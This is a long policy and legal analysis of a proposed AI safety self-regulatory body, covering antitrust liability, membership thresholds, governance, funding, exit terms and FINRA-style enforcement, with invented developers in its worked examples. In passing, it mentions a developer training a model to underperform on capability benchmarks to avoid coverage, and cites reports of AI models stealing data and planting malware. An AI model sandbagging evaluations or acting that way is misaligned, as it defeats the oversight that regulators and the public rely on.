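Antitrust law treats an agreement between separate companies, known as concerted action, more strictly than the conduct of a single company. SAFA's members might argue that a suspension was the act of one corporation, SAFA, and so involved no agreement. The National Football League tried a version of this argument.

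The NFL is an unincorporated association of 32 separately owned teams. In 1963 the teams formed a separate corporation, NFL Properties, to license their names and logos. It licensed several makers of caps until December 2000, when the teams voted to let it grant exclusive licenses. It then gave Reebok a ten-year exclusive license for headwear and did not renew American Needle's license. American Needle sued. Two lower courts decided that the league, the teams and the licensing company were a single entity for this purpose and so could not conspire with one another.

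The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court must consider whether an agreement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking" that would otherwise compete, because legal form does not settle the matter. A parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary have the same interests, so they do not count as separate. The Saints and the Colts are separate because a hat maker
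could treat them as two potentially competing suppliers.

Stevens relied on an earlier case about Sealy, a company that a group of mattress manufacturers controlled and used to divide sales territories. There the Court had looked at "the identity of the persons who act, rather than the label of their hats." Because the manufacturers ran Sealy, the Court treated its restrictions as theirs.

The Court found the status of NFL Properties a closer question than that of the teams acting directly. The company had its own management, and the teams shared most of its revenue equally. But the 32 teams controlled its licensing decisions, and each still owned its own trademarks and sought its own profits. The league also argued that teams have to cooperate to produce football at all. Stevens accepted that this might justify an agreement, but not that it meant no agreement existed. The Court sent the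 case back to the lower courts to decide whether the exclusive license was unreasonable.

If SAFA copied the Frontier Model Forum's member-appointed board, a vote to suspend a competitor's model would look very much like concerted action, because the founders own their models separately and compete to sell them. They also depend on each other less than football teams do, since a developer can make a model alone.

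An independent panel would give the founders a better argument, particularly if no founder could dismiss or overrule its members. That might not be enough, because the panel would be applying rules the founders had agreed on, and a claimant could challenge those rules instead of the panel's decision. A panel is most useful to the body's members when the complaint is that someone applied a reasonable rule dishonestly.

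A member that voted against the suspension would be less likely to be held liable than one that voted for it, because membership alone does not make a company a party to an association's violations. In *Coronado Coal*, the national union escaped liability for a strike that its own district had called. But a member that voted against the suspension and then helped enforce it would lose much of the benefit of its vote.

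### Whoever carries it out

SAFA probably could not switch a model off itself. It would have to threaten the developer into withdrawing the model, or ask a supplier to cut off the developer's computing power. One party would then decide on the sanction and another would carry it out, as happened when the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) sought to punish a basketball coach.

The NCAA was an unincorporated association of about 960 universities and colleges. In 1977 it found that the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) had committed 38 violations of its rules, ten of which involved the coach, Jerry Tarkanian. It put the team on probation for two years and told the university to explain why it should not face further penalties if it kept Tarkanian in its athletics program during the probation. The university's vice president doubted the evidence but concluded that UNLV, as a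 member, could not substitute its own judgment for the NCAA's. UNLV suspended Tarkanian. The NCAA's lawyer told the US Supreme Court at oral argument that the university's other options were to refuse and risk heavier penalties or to leave the association.

Tarkanian sued, arguing that he had been denied due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution requires of government. UNLV had to provide it because it is a state university, but the NCAA was private and had to provide it only if its role counted as an act of the state. The Nevada courts held that it did.

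In *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), the US Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. UNLV had suspended Tarkanian, and the NCAA had only threatened UNLV. The NCAA could not discipline a university employee directly or subpoena witnesses, and its most severe sanction was to expel the university. Tarkanian argued that UNLV had no practical choice. The majority doubted this, and added that a private monopolist does not become part of the state even if it forces a state agency to do something. Tarkanian continued coaching because he had obtained a court order against the suspension, as *Justices Uphold NCAA Over Tarkanian* reported in the Los Angeles Times.

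In *Tarkanian*, the Court decided only which of two organizations had to respect a constitutional right. A private body can still be liable under tort or antitrust law for harm it brings about by threats. Some athletic associations are also state actors for constitutional purposes. The US Supreme Court held in 2001 that Tennessee's school athletic association was one because public schools and officials were so entwined in running it. SAFA, as planned, would have no public members.

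Because the NCAA had argued with UNLV for years, the majority in *Tarkanian* called it an agent of the remaining members rather than of UNLV. Those members competed with UNLV and wanted the recruiting rules enforced. A suspended developer could quote this remark against SAFA in an antitrust case.

SAFA's best reply might be that the developer had withdrawn the model voluntarily. A developer could leave SAFA and continue selling, whereas a university that left the NCAA would have lost its place in major college sports. To preserve its claim, a developer would want to say in writing that it was complying under protest.

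A cloud company that cut off a developer would need its own legal defense. It would breach its hosting contract unless the contract allowed it to act on SAFA's orders. Acting reluctantly would be a weak defense under antitrust law, since American courts have long held that a company can join an unlawful agreement by giving in to it. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, so it could both vote for a suspension and carry it out.

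### Several defendants and one judgment

A company that wins an antitrust suit recovers three times its loss, plus its legal costs. Everyone who took part in the violation is jointly and severally liable, so the claimant can collect the full amount from any one of them.

In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the US Supreme Court decided whether a defendant that pays damages for price-fixing can make its fellow wrongdoers pay a share, a right called contribution. A New Orleans construction company had accused Texas Industries, a concrete supplier, of fixing prices with unnamed competitors. A lawyer in the case explained at oral argument that the company could sue just one of them if it wished. Texas Industries learned the names of the three others and sought contribution from them.

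The Court unanimously refused. Chief Justice Warren Burger described the arguments on both sides without choosing between them. Supporters of contribution argued that sharing liability would be fairer and might encourage a lone defendant to give evidence against the rest. Opponents argued that the chance of having to pay everything could deter companies from conspiring at all. Burger found no right to contribution in the antitrust statutes and left the matter to Congress.

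In the tin case, Templeman called joint liability without contribution "devoid of logic and justice." If the members had owed the Council's debts, the creditors would have collected everything from Britain, which would have had to negotiate with the other states to get any of it back. The American rule against contribution has had its critics too. Reasoner told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that scholars and Congress had debated it at length (*Prepared Statement of Harry M. Reasoner*, 2005). The commission recommended in 2007 that Congress allow contribution, but Congress did not act.

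### A hypothetical: the $900 million judgment

Four invented developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, belong to a body like SAFA. The body holds $50 million and has no insurance. Alder, Birch and Cedar vote to suspend Dogwood's new model, and Dogwood loses $300 million. A court finds that the three conspired to keep a competitor off the market and trebles the damages to $900 million, plus legal costs.

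If the four developers have only a contract, there is no body to sue. The $50 million is in an escrow account and belongs to the members. Dogwood can collect the whole $900 million from Alder, and Alder cannot make Birch or Cedar pay any of it. An equal split would have cost Alder, Birch and Cedar $300 million each.

If the body is an association, Dogwood can also sue it and reach its $50 million. Dogwood can again collect the remaining $850 million from any of the three companies, because the revised uniform act protects members from the association's liabilities but not from the consequences of their own conduct. The figures are the same if the body is incorporated. In both cases, the three companies gain only the body's $50 million toward the judgment, and they probably contributed most of that money themselves.

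Legal form matters more if the facts resemble *Hydrolevel*. Suppose an engineer on loan from Alder rigs the test with Alder's knowledge but without Birch's or Cedar's. Alder settles before trial for $100 million. Courts generally subtract a settlement after trebling the damages, so an incorporated body owes the remaining $800 million but can pay only $50 million. Dogwood ends up with $150 million, half of its $300 million loss, and Birch and Cedar pay nothing. In an association at common law, Dogwood could at least argue that Birch and Cedar shared responsibility for the association's agent and owed the other $750 million.

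In a third version, the body honestly believes the test result but breaks a promise in its membership agreement to hear Dogwood first. This is a breach of contract, and the damages are not trebled.

| Form | Three members conspired: $900 million | One member rigged the test and settled for $100 million: $800 million remains | The body broke its own procedure: $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Any of the three pays up to the full amount | No body to sue, so only others who took part can owe it | Signatories that broke the contract pay, on its terms |
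| Association at common law | Body's $50 million, and any of the three for the rest | Body's $50 million, and possibly the other members | Body's $50 million, and possibly members that authorized the agreement |
| Association under the revised act | Body's $50 million, and any of the three for the rest | Body's $50 million, with $750 million unpaid | Body's $50 million, with $250 million unpaid |
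| Nonprofit corporation | Body's $50 million, and any of the three for the rest | Body's $50 million, with $750 million unpaid | Body's $50 million, with $250 million unpaid |

These figures leave out a 2004 federal law that limits antitrust damages against some standards organizations to the claimant's actual loss, if the organization has notified the government of its work in advance. The law requires open and balanced procedures, which a body of three founders might lack, and suspending a model may not count as standards work. If SAFA qualified, it would still owe Dogwood $300 million. The law does not cover member companies, so they could still be liable for the full $900 million.

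### Indemnities and insurance

Few people would serve on a panel that suspends models unless they were indemnified, meaning that someone else had promised to cover their losses. Delaware allows a corporation to indemnify its directors, officers and agents against outside claims if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed that they were serving its interests, or at least not harming them. This would cover an honest panelist but not an engineer who rigged a test. SAFA could pay only from its own assets, which the same lawsuit might already have used up.

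The members could promise to cover SAFA's losses, but that would undo much of the protection they gained by incorporating. They would also need to word the promise carefully. In the hypothetical, an equal levy on all four members to raise the missing $250 million of contract damages would make Dogwood pay $62.5 million toward its own compensation.

Members could also be held to a promise of this kind after they no longer wanted to pay. One of the Tin Council's creditors asked for a receiver who could pursue the Council's claims against its member states, and the Lords refused because those claims rested on a treaty. SAFA's claims against its members would rest on contract, so if SAFA went bankrupt, its trustee could sue them for an unpaid levy as an ordinary debt.

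Members that fear paying for one another can agree in advance how to divide a judgment. *Texas Industries* denied defendants a right to contribution but did not forbid them to create one by contract, and antitrust defendants often sign judgment-sharing agreements. If the members had agreed to equal shares, Alder could recover $300 million each from Birch and Cedar. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement if the parties made it to prepare for a deliberate violation.

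SAFA might also ask members to waive in advance their right to sue over enforcement decisions. The waiver could block many complaints about negligence or procedure. It would probably fail against antitrust suits, the most expensive kind, because American courts are generally unwilling to enforce advance waivers of such claims.

Insurance would be most useful for legal fees and honest mistakes. Policies for directors and officers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has established it. Some exclude antitrust claims or cap what they pay on them, and state law can affect whether an insurer may pay the trebled part of an award. An insurer would also have little experience for pricing the risk of suspending a frontier model. It might well insist on independent testers and a right of appeal, both of which would be useful in themselves.

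### What legal form can and cannot shift

Incorporating SAFA can protect the founders from liability for its ordinary debts and for wrongs in which they had no part, but not from liability for a suspension they agreed on among themselves. Under any legal form, they would have to give up control of the decision to reduce that risk.

The more clearly members have given up control of a decision to an independent panel, the less chance a developer that SAFA wrongly suspends has of collecting from the other members, and the more it depends on SAFA's $50 million. To cover even the untrebled loss in the hypothetical, SAFA would need another $250 million in reserves, insurance or members' guarantees.

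Without that money, SAFA might hesitate to use its powers. A developer facing suspension could threaten to sue for three times the $300 million it stood to lose. SAFA's directors would have to decide whether they were sure enough of a test result to risk the whole organization on it, and might settle for a private warning instead.

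## Who belongs, who votes, who pays and who can leave

SAFA could suspend a model only if the model's developer had come under SAFA's rules. A company comes under a private body's rules either by agreeing to them or because a law requires it.

FINRA relies on both. Federal law gives applicants the reason to sign an agreement that FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* require. In it, they agree to obey the securities laws, FINRA's own rules, and all "decisions issued and sanctions imposed" under them, and to pay whatever dues FINRA sets "from time to time."

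SAFA's power over its members would come only from their agreement to join. American courts generally treat an organization's bylaws as a contract with its members, and that contract can include rules the organization adopts later. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court considered such a rule at ATP Tour, the nonstock corporation that runs men's professional tennis. The board had adopted a bylaw requiring members who sued the ATP and lost to pay its legal costs. The German and Qatari tennis federations had joined years earlier and agreed to obey the bylaws as amended. The court held that such a bylaw could bind members who joined before it was adopted, unless the board had an improper purpose. A Delaware SAFA could therefore probably add a new safety test and hold a founder to it, if the founder had accepted future amendments when it joined.

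An agreement does not bind companies or people who never consented to it. *Applicant Eric S. Smith Reply Brief* (Smith, 2021) challenged a FINRA disciplinary case by arguing that FINRA could discipline only its members and people who had consented to its rules, and that Smith was neither. This was one side's argument, and FINRA's bylaws do cover some unregistered people who control a member firm. They also treat a company that takes over a member's business as the member's successor. SAFA would need similar clauses, or a developer could release a risky model through an affiliate that had not agreed to its rules.

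### Three tests for entry

Thomas would include any organization that maintains a model trained with 10²⁶ or more floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. In July 2026 only a handful of models on the market met that threshold. The test is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing it used, but it measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do. Google considers a count of operations both too broad and too narrow. It would use 10²⁶ only until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the new body wrote a better test, based on whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

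Hassabis would decide which developers are covered by their models' capability, as measured by the standards body's own benchmarks. This would catch a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether its developer is covered, and a developer that has not joined need not share its model before release. A developer that wanted to stay out could also train its model to do badly on the benchmarks.

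Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of Thomas's figure, but only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial condition could exclude a startup that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's computing threshold. An H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs very roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ training operations an hour in practice, so that run would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, it would cost $140 million to $210 million, which a startup could pay while remaining well below both financial limits.

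Three invented developers show how the tests differ:

| Developer | 10²⁶ operations (Thomas; Google for now) | Benchmarks (Hassabis) | Computing and money (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with a model excellent at hacking, trained on 3 × 10²⁵ operations; spends $200 million on research | Out | In | Out |
| Startup with a similar model, trained on 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations; spends $400 million on research | In | In | Out |
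| Large company with a mediocre model, trained on 2 × 10²⁶ operations; spends $3 billion on research | In | Out | In |

The benchmark test gives the most sensible answers in the table, but it also leaves the most discretion to whoever writes the benchmarks. Thomas would have the supervising agency set the threshold, because the threshold determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and existing members would want to set it in their own favor. Thomas would also let the agency designate a developer that had plainly arranged its affairs to stay outside. Anthropic would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Hassabis would let the standards body choose its own benchmarks under federal oversight, while SAFA would choose its own with nobody overseeing it.

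A developer that crosses a voluntary body's membership threshold can still decline to join. SAFA's threshold would determine whom the founders invited and perhaps whom the public blamed for refusing.

### Meta, xAI and open-weight models

The Frontier Model Forum judges applicants on conduct as well as size. According to its *Membership* page, a member has to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and show that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release. Meta is a member, so it has already accepted some of what SAFA would ask. Its absence from SAFA's expected first round probably has more to do with Zuckerberg's opposition and with doubts about which models count as frontier. xAI stayed out of the Forum, but Musk praised Hassabis's plan for a much stronger body, so the founders might get further with xAI than its record suggests.

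Open-weight models are harder for SAFA to cover. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run a copy. SAFA could not suspend such a model after release because the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also retrain them to remove safeguards, so any useful check has to happen before release.

Thomas would put the burden on companies that deploy open-weight models in the United States. The supervising agency could keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. A company could deploy only a registered model and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. These companies would answer to the agency and have no part in the SRO. Hassabis would apply the same benchmarks to open and closed models and give open-source representatives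 seats on the board. SAFA could copy the board seats but not the registry, since it has no authority over a company that only downloads a model.

### Foreign developers

Thomas would make foreign developers obey the SRO's rules without giving them votes or board seats. Foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on rules for the American market or examine the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. He compares this to the stock exchanges, where foreign companies list their shares under rules they did not help write.

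The law would bar cloud companies, resellers and deployers from offering a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get around this, but expects it to work for businesses, which account for most of the use and much of the risk. In the long run, he favors Google's idea that each country would test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals.

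These arrangements depend on a statute. Without one, SAFA would have to persuade Cohere or a Chinese laboratory to sign, and a company has little reason to accept rules written by its competitors if it cannot vote on them. SAFA could offer developers from allied countries full membership and exclude them only from the classified tests. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organizations, partly because the EU or Japan would be reluctant to accept an American industry body's verdicts.

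### Could the founders keep competitors out?

The founders could misuse the entry line. If they set it low, small competitors would have to pay for tests whose cost a large company would hardly notice. If they set it high, or chose benchmarks that suited their own models, competitors might be unable to get a certificate that customers had come to expect. 李 reports that some people fear SAFA could become a new barrier to entry and make it hard for competitors, especially open-source developers, to help set standards.

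Supporters of a standards body have mainly answered the complaint about cost. Hassabis would exempt startups and universities whose models are below the frontier, and would let any organization qualify as a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model. Thomas adds that taking part costs very little compared with frontier computing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for rules that reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law," with mandatory tests only for the most capable systems.

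An exemption from testing does not help a startup that loses a contract because a bank buys only SAFA-tested models. SAFA could reduce this problem by testing any developer's model on request, for a fee that covers the cost. It could also adopt a threshold written by an outsider, such as one that CAISI might publish. The founders would still run SAFA, but they would have less say over their competitors' obligations. Excluding a competitor to harm it can also break antitrust law.

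The complaint is harder to dismiss because OpenAI itself wrote in a June paper that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone," must ultimately determine the rules. By September OpenAI was planning a body without government oversight, though reportedly at the White House's prompting.

### Seats on the board

In April, Thomas wanted to give every member company a board seat. By July he preferred that members elect a smaller number of industry governors. An elected governor needs support from several companies, so is less able to push for a rule that helps only one. A seat for each company also makes the board too large once independent governors join it. Thomas would let each founder keep a seat at first, then switch to elections once membership passed a set number.

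FINRA's member firms elect seven of its ten industry governors, voting in groups based on firm size. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) counted 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones in April. Each of these two groups elects three governors, or one for every 52 large firms and one for every 949 small ones. SAFA could hardly run such an election with three founders, because any two could agree to keep the third off the board.

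Independent governors are supposed to stop the industry from controlling the body's decisions. Thomas wants them to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and counts 12 public and 10 industry governors at FINRA. FINRA now describes a board of 22, with 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. The current chair comes from a brokerage firm. FINRA's bylaws require more public governors than industry governors, and the board can't do business unless at least half of the public governors are present.

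Reserving seats for independent governors does not guarantee that the people who fill them are independent. Nguyen and colleagues mention "composition drift," the concern that public governors' changing conflicts of interest can pull a board away from public priorities. Thomas would have a mostly independent committee nominate each new governor, who would then need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Because the first board has no sitting independents, Thomas would have a statute name the first ones or set up a committee to select them. SAFA's founders would have to choose the first independents themselves or let someone else do it.

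A more thorough separation has worked in accounting. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts how the accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sat on the board, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. This is encouraging for SAFA as a writer of rules, but less so as an enforcer. The accounting board does not punish companies, and the committee it replaced accepted reform because it wanted the SEC to recognize its standards.

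### When one member is accused

A member accused of breaking the rules should not vote on its own case. In a body of three founders, that leaves two voters, and a majority requires both. Either one could block a finding, so the accused would need only one ally. In a body of twelve, eleven members would remain and a majority would be six, so no single competitor could convict the accused or block a finding on its own.

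Ties between members make this worse. Google has invested in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. If Anthropic were accused, OpenAI could reasonably ask Google to stand aside too, which would leave OpenAI as the only judge of a direct competitor. Thomas mentions voting blocs based on cross-ownership as one reason for an independent majority.

The table assumes one vote per seat and a simple majority of those still entitled to vote.

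| Body | Who stands aside | Votes left | Votes needed for a finding | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three founders | The accused | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Three founders | The accused and an investor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve members | The accused | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Twelve members | The accused and an investor | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Three founders and five independents | The accused | 7 | 4 | 4 |
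| Three founders and five independents | The accused and an investor | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Five independents would therefore make a body of three founders work much more like a body of twelve. If one founder were accused, the independents could reach a finding even if the other two founders opposed it. Founders are also tempted to go easy on one another because any of them could be accused later, and the independents would reduce that temptation.

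The quorum, the number who must attend for a vote to count, must also be set carefully. If SAFA had three seats and required two for a meeting, one founder could protect the accused by staying away.

### Dues and a levy on computing

Suppose SAFA needs $60 million a year and its three founders pay equal dues. If one stops paying, SAFA loses $20 million, a third of its budget. With twelve members paying equally, it would lose $5 million. FINRA can give a firm that falls behind on its dues 15 days' written notice and then suspend it, and suspension threatens the firm's whole business. If SAFA suspended a founder for not paying, it would lose the money and might give the founder the exit it wanted. Britain's Press Complaints Commission lost the Express newspapers in 2011 after their owner stopped contributing.

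Thomas proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, including users of foreign and open-weight models on American servers, so no single developer could threaten the budget. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates to keep the body from being underfunded or growing without limit, and the supervising agency would approve the budget.

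SAFA cannot impose a levy, but it could ask cloud companies to agree to a charge by contract. Google would then pay as a cloud company instead of as a developer, and the other obvious payers would be Microsoft and Amazon, which have large investments in AI developers. The threat to withhold money would remain, but it would come from cloud companies instead of developers.

A simpler protection is to commit members for longer. The Frontier Model Forum asks its members to help fund its safety work for at least three years. If SAFA's agreement fixed their dues for three years, SAFA could sue for any unpaid dues as a debt. Collecting the money in advance would be safer still, because SAFA would have to meet its payroll while a lawsuit was pending.

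A founder could also pay its dues but stop sending models for testing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want companies to commit both money and access to their models for several years in the same agreement, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. The researchers compare developers paying for their own evaluation to bond issuers paying the credit-rating agencies, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Their proposal would fund the writing of standards entirely from outside the industry and use the industry's money for shared testing tools. It is unclear who would supply the outside money for SAFA.

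### Leaving

A FINRA member can resign at any time, but the resignation takes effect only once 30 days have passed, the member has paid its debts to FINRA, and any pending disciplinary case has ended. FINRA can waive the wait. For two years after the resignation, FINRA can still bring a complaint over conduct that began while the firm was a member. *Notice To Members 91-60*, issued by FINRA's predecessor, proposed extending this period from one year to two, and the change took effect on 15 April 1992.

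If SAFA copied these terms, it could still discipline a developer that released an untested model on 1 March and resigned on 11 March. If SAFA had opened a case on 10 March, the developer would remain a member until the case ended. If SAFA had not noticed the breach, the resignation would take effect on 10 April, and SAFA would have two years from then to file a complaint. But SAFA's rules would not cover a model that the developer released on 11 April.

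The American Bar Association's model nonprofit act lets members resign at any time, but resigning does not release them from existing obligations. SAFA could also require a former member to keep other members' secrets, hand over records and pay any fine imposed later for a breach it committed as a member. If SAFA prolonged a case for years to keep a member from leaving, a court might well limit the delay to a reasonable time.

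These terms deal with past breaches but do little to stop a developer that is willing to leave before breaking a rule. It can give notice, wait 30 days and release the model as an outsider. A member that leaves or is expelled loses the value of membership, and a penalty larger than that loss will not make such a developer comply.

The same limit applies to SAFA's other powers. An independent majority could outvote a founder on a costly new test, but the founder could leave before the test took effect. A founder could also leave if the board raised dues or added members to dilute the founders' votes. Each founder would therefore have an informal veto over anything it disliked more than leaving. The veto would be especially strong in a body of three, because if one founder left, the other two would be following rules that a major competitor no longer followed, and they might leave as well.

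A longer notice period, such as a year, would help because the rules would probably still cover a departing developer's next major release, and its competitors would have time to adjust. The founders could also commit themselves for three years, as the Forum does with funding. But making it harder to leave would give Meta, xAI and smaller developers more reason not to join.

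## From suspected breach to decision

Suppose Birch, one of the developers in the $900 million hypothetical, releases a model on 1 March. SAFA's rules require every new model to pass a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and SAFA has no record that Birch ran the test. SAFA has to find out what happened, give Birch a chance to answer, and reach a decision that Birch's competitors, and possibly a court, will accept.

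### How SAFA would find out

An audit might reveal the missing test, but perhaps not soon. Google proposes annual audits, so an audit in January would come ten months after the March release. Google would also give auditors "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents," such as model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its tests. This protects trade secrets, but if the model card omits a biological test, an auditor who sees only the card can't tell whether Birch's engineers skipped the test or ran it and disliked the result. Thomas would have the body's own staff audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, including models that a developer uses only internally.

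The attestation that Google wants before each major release would help SAFA more. If Birch had signed a statement in February that it had run every required test, SAFA could simply ask for the result.

Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and only if the developer notices. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes one incident in which AI models stole data and another in which they planted malware. Nobody detected either at the time, and the public has only the companies' promise to disclose the next one. State laws help a little, because SAFA could compare Birch's public safety framework with what Birch did. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish such a framework and explain their approach to catastrophic risks, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. However, the piece criticizes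 such laws for leaving developers "grading their own homework."

Birch's employees are the most likely to know that it skipped a test. FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud, and Thomas wants strong protection for whistleblowers in an AI body. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. That list does not include private bodies such as SAFA, so the members' agreement would have to prohibit them from punishing employees who talk to SAFA or using confidentiality clauses against those employees.

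SAFA could also run the missing test itself once the model was on sale. The result would show whether the model was dangerous, but not whether Birch had checked in February. A good result would therefore not clear Birch, though a bad one would make the case much more urgent.

### The duty to hand over records

FINRA has no subpoena power, so it relies on Rule 8210, which lets its staff demand information, copy a firm's books and records, and question people under oath. In *Compliance With Information and Testimony Requests* (2025), FINRA reminded its members that the duty covers documents someone else holds if the member has a right to demand them. FINRA's members have registered staff in about 75 countries, and they cannot cite foreign secrecy laws as a reason not to comply.

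A request for information does not mean FINRA has concluded that anyone did wrong, according to its FAQ. A firm can withhold material covered by attorney-client privilege, but failing to answer is itself an offense. FINRA can respond by opening an expedited case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm.

SAFA could write a similar duty into its membership agreement. It would want the raw logs of Birch's tests, the emails in which managers approved the release, and any records that an outside laboratory or cloud company holds for Birch. But SAFA's threat of expulsion would be weaker than FINRA's, because Birch might leave SAFA rather than hand over an email in which its engineers discussed skipping the test.

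A rule about missing records would be harder to evade. The agreement could require members to keep a dated record of each test and let a panel treat a missing record as proof that the test never took place, so Birch could gain nothing by refusing to cooperate.

FINRA has power over individual brokers, but SAFA would have contracts only with companies, so an engineer who approved the release and then changed jobs could refuse to testify. Thomas suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off on tests, so that SAFA could revoke their licenses. He also notes that people FINRA investigates lack protections like the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, and that a statute could add them. SAFA could promise an engineer confidentiality, but it could not stop a prosecutor from obtaining the transcript.

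### Charge and hearing

FINRA's Department of Enforcement investigates cases and brings charges, while a separate Office of Hearing Officers runs the hearings. According to FINRA's *Guide to the Disciplinary Hearing Process*, the department files a complaint naming the rules it believes the firm broke. The firm must admit or deny each allegation and state its defenses, because the hearing panel will not consider any defense the firm leaves out. The firm can inspect the documents that staff gathered in the investigation, except for some categories, such as privileged documents and those that would identify a confidential source.

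Suppose Birch argues in its defense that the rule did not apply because the model was only an update of one that had already passed. It also argues that a similar test it had run itself was good enough.

At the hearing, witnesses testify under oath, and both sides and the panel can question them. Formal rules of evidence do not apply. The panel decides by majority and gives its reasons in writing, and any member can publish a dissent. If Birch ignored the complaint, FINRA's procedure would give it a second notice and 14 more days to respond. After that, the hearing officer could treat the allegations as admitted and impose a penalty, so a member cannot block a case by ignoring it.

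The table applies FINRA's time limits to Birch. It assumes that SAFA serves the complaint on 1 June, the hearing ends on 15 September, and the panel finishes deliberating on 1 December. The panel could shorten some deadlines or extend others.

| Step | FINRA's limit | Birch's case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the complaint | 25 days after service | 26 June |
| First conference, and start of access to documents | 21 days after the answer | 17 July |
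| Written arguments after the hearing | 60 days after the hearing | 14 November |
| Written decision | 60 days after deliberations | 30 January |
| Notice of appeal | 25 days after service of the decision | 24 February |

On this schedule, Birch would learn the result 11 months after the release. If it had skipped the test to gain eight weeks, it would have had that head start long before then, and might well have already replaced the model.

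FINRA has a faster procedure for restricting a firm while an appeal is pending. Enforcement has ten days to ask for restrictions, the firm has ten days to respond, and the hearing officer rules within 20 more. SAFA would need a similar procedure at the start of a case, so that a panel could order Birch to complete the test, or limit access to the model, while the argument over blame continued.

### Repair before punishment

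Under Thomas's proposal, when staff found a possible violation and the developer disputed it, the two sides would first enter a settlement process meant to fix the problem rather than punish anyone. The body would hold a formal hearing only in the rare cases it could not settle. The loser could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court.

This approach suits many faults. If Birch's monitoring were poor, the public would benefit more from better monitoring than from a year of litigation. The approach works less well for a skipped test. Birch could run the test in April, pass, and keep everything it earned in March. If every member expected that outcome, the rule would in practice allow them to test late. Google's proposal to let companies fix problems before an audit report is final has the same weakness.

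SAFA could order the repair at once and decide later whether Birch broke the rule. It could model a settlement on FINRA's. A firm can settle with FINRA without admitting or denying liability, but it must consent to findings of fact and of violations and give up its right to a hearing and an appeal. A settlement on those terms would end Birch's case quickly and leave a record that SAFA could use if Birch did the same thing again.

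### Rivals as judges

A FINRA panel has three members. A hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs it, and the other two usually come from a pool of current and former industry members of FINRA's committees. FINRA has about 3,000 firms to draw on, so it can find panelists whose employers have no stake in the case, whereas every current member of SAFA would be a competitor of Birch.

Suppose suspending Birch's model would bring Alder $30 million in extra sales. Alder also thinks it has a one in five chance of facing a charge itself within a few years. If Birch took revenge then, Alder would lose $200 million, so the expected cost of voting against Birch is $40 million. Alder does better by acquitting. If the chance of a charge were one in ten, the expected cost would be $20 million, and Alder would do better by convicting. Neither calculation depends on whether Birch ran the test. Companies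 may be more principled than this, but Birch and the public would have no way to tell.

Thomas regards the rivalry as an advantage. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will always benefit from enforcing it. That is a good reason to let competitors file complaints and submit evidence, since they understand the technology and have an incentive to look hard for breaches. But it doesn't justify letting them vote, because a panelist from Alder could benefit from a ruling against Birch and would also get to read Birch's test logs.

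A better panel for SAFA might consist of a retired judge and two technical experts, none of whom works for a member or owns shares in one. Such experts are scarce, partly because people who leave a frontier developer often keep their shares. SAFA could pay panelists well and recruit them from universities and government laboratories. It could also appoint them for fixed terms, so that no member could remove one after an unwelcome decision.

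The AI developers' body could easily copy FINRA's conflict-of-interest rules. Candidates check for conflicts before they join a hearing panel and keep checking as new information appears. They must withdraw if anyone could reasonably question their fairness, and neither side may discuss the merits with them privately. The chief hearing officer assigns hearing officers in rotation where practicable, which makes it harder to pick a friendly one. Only FINRA's chief executive can dismiss a hearing officer, and the officer can appeal the dismissal to a committee of the board.

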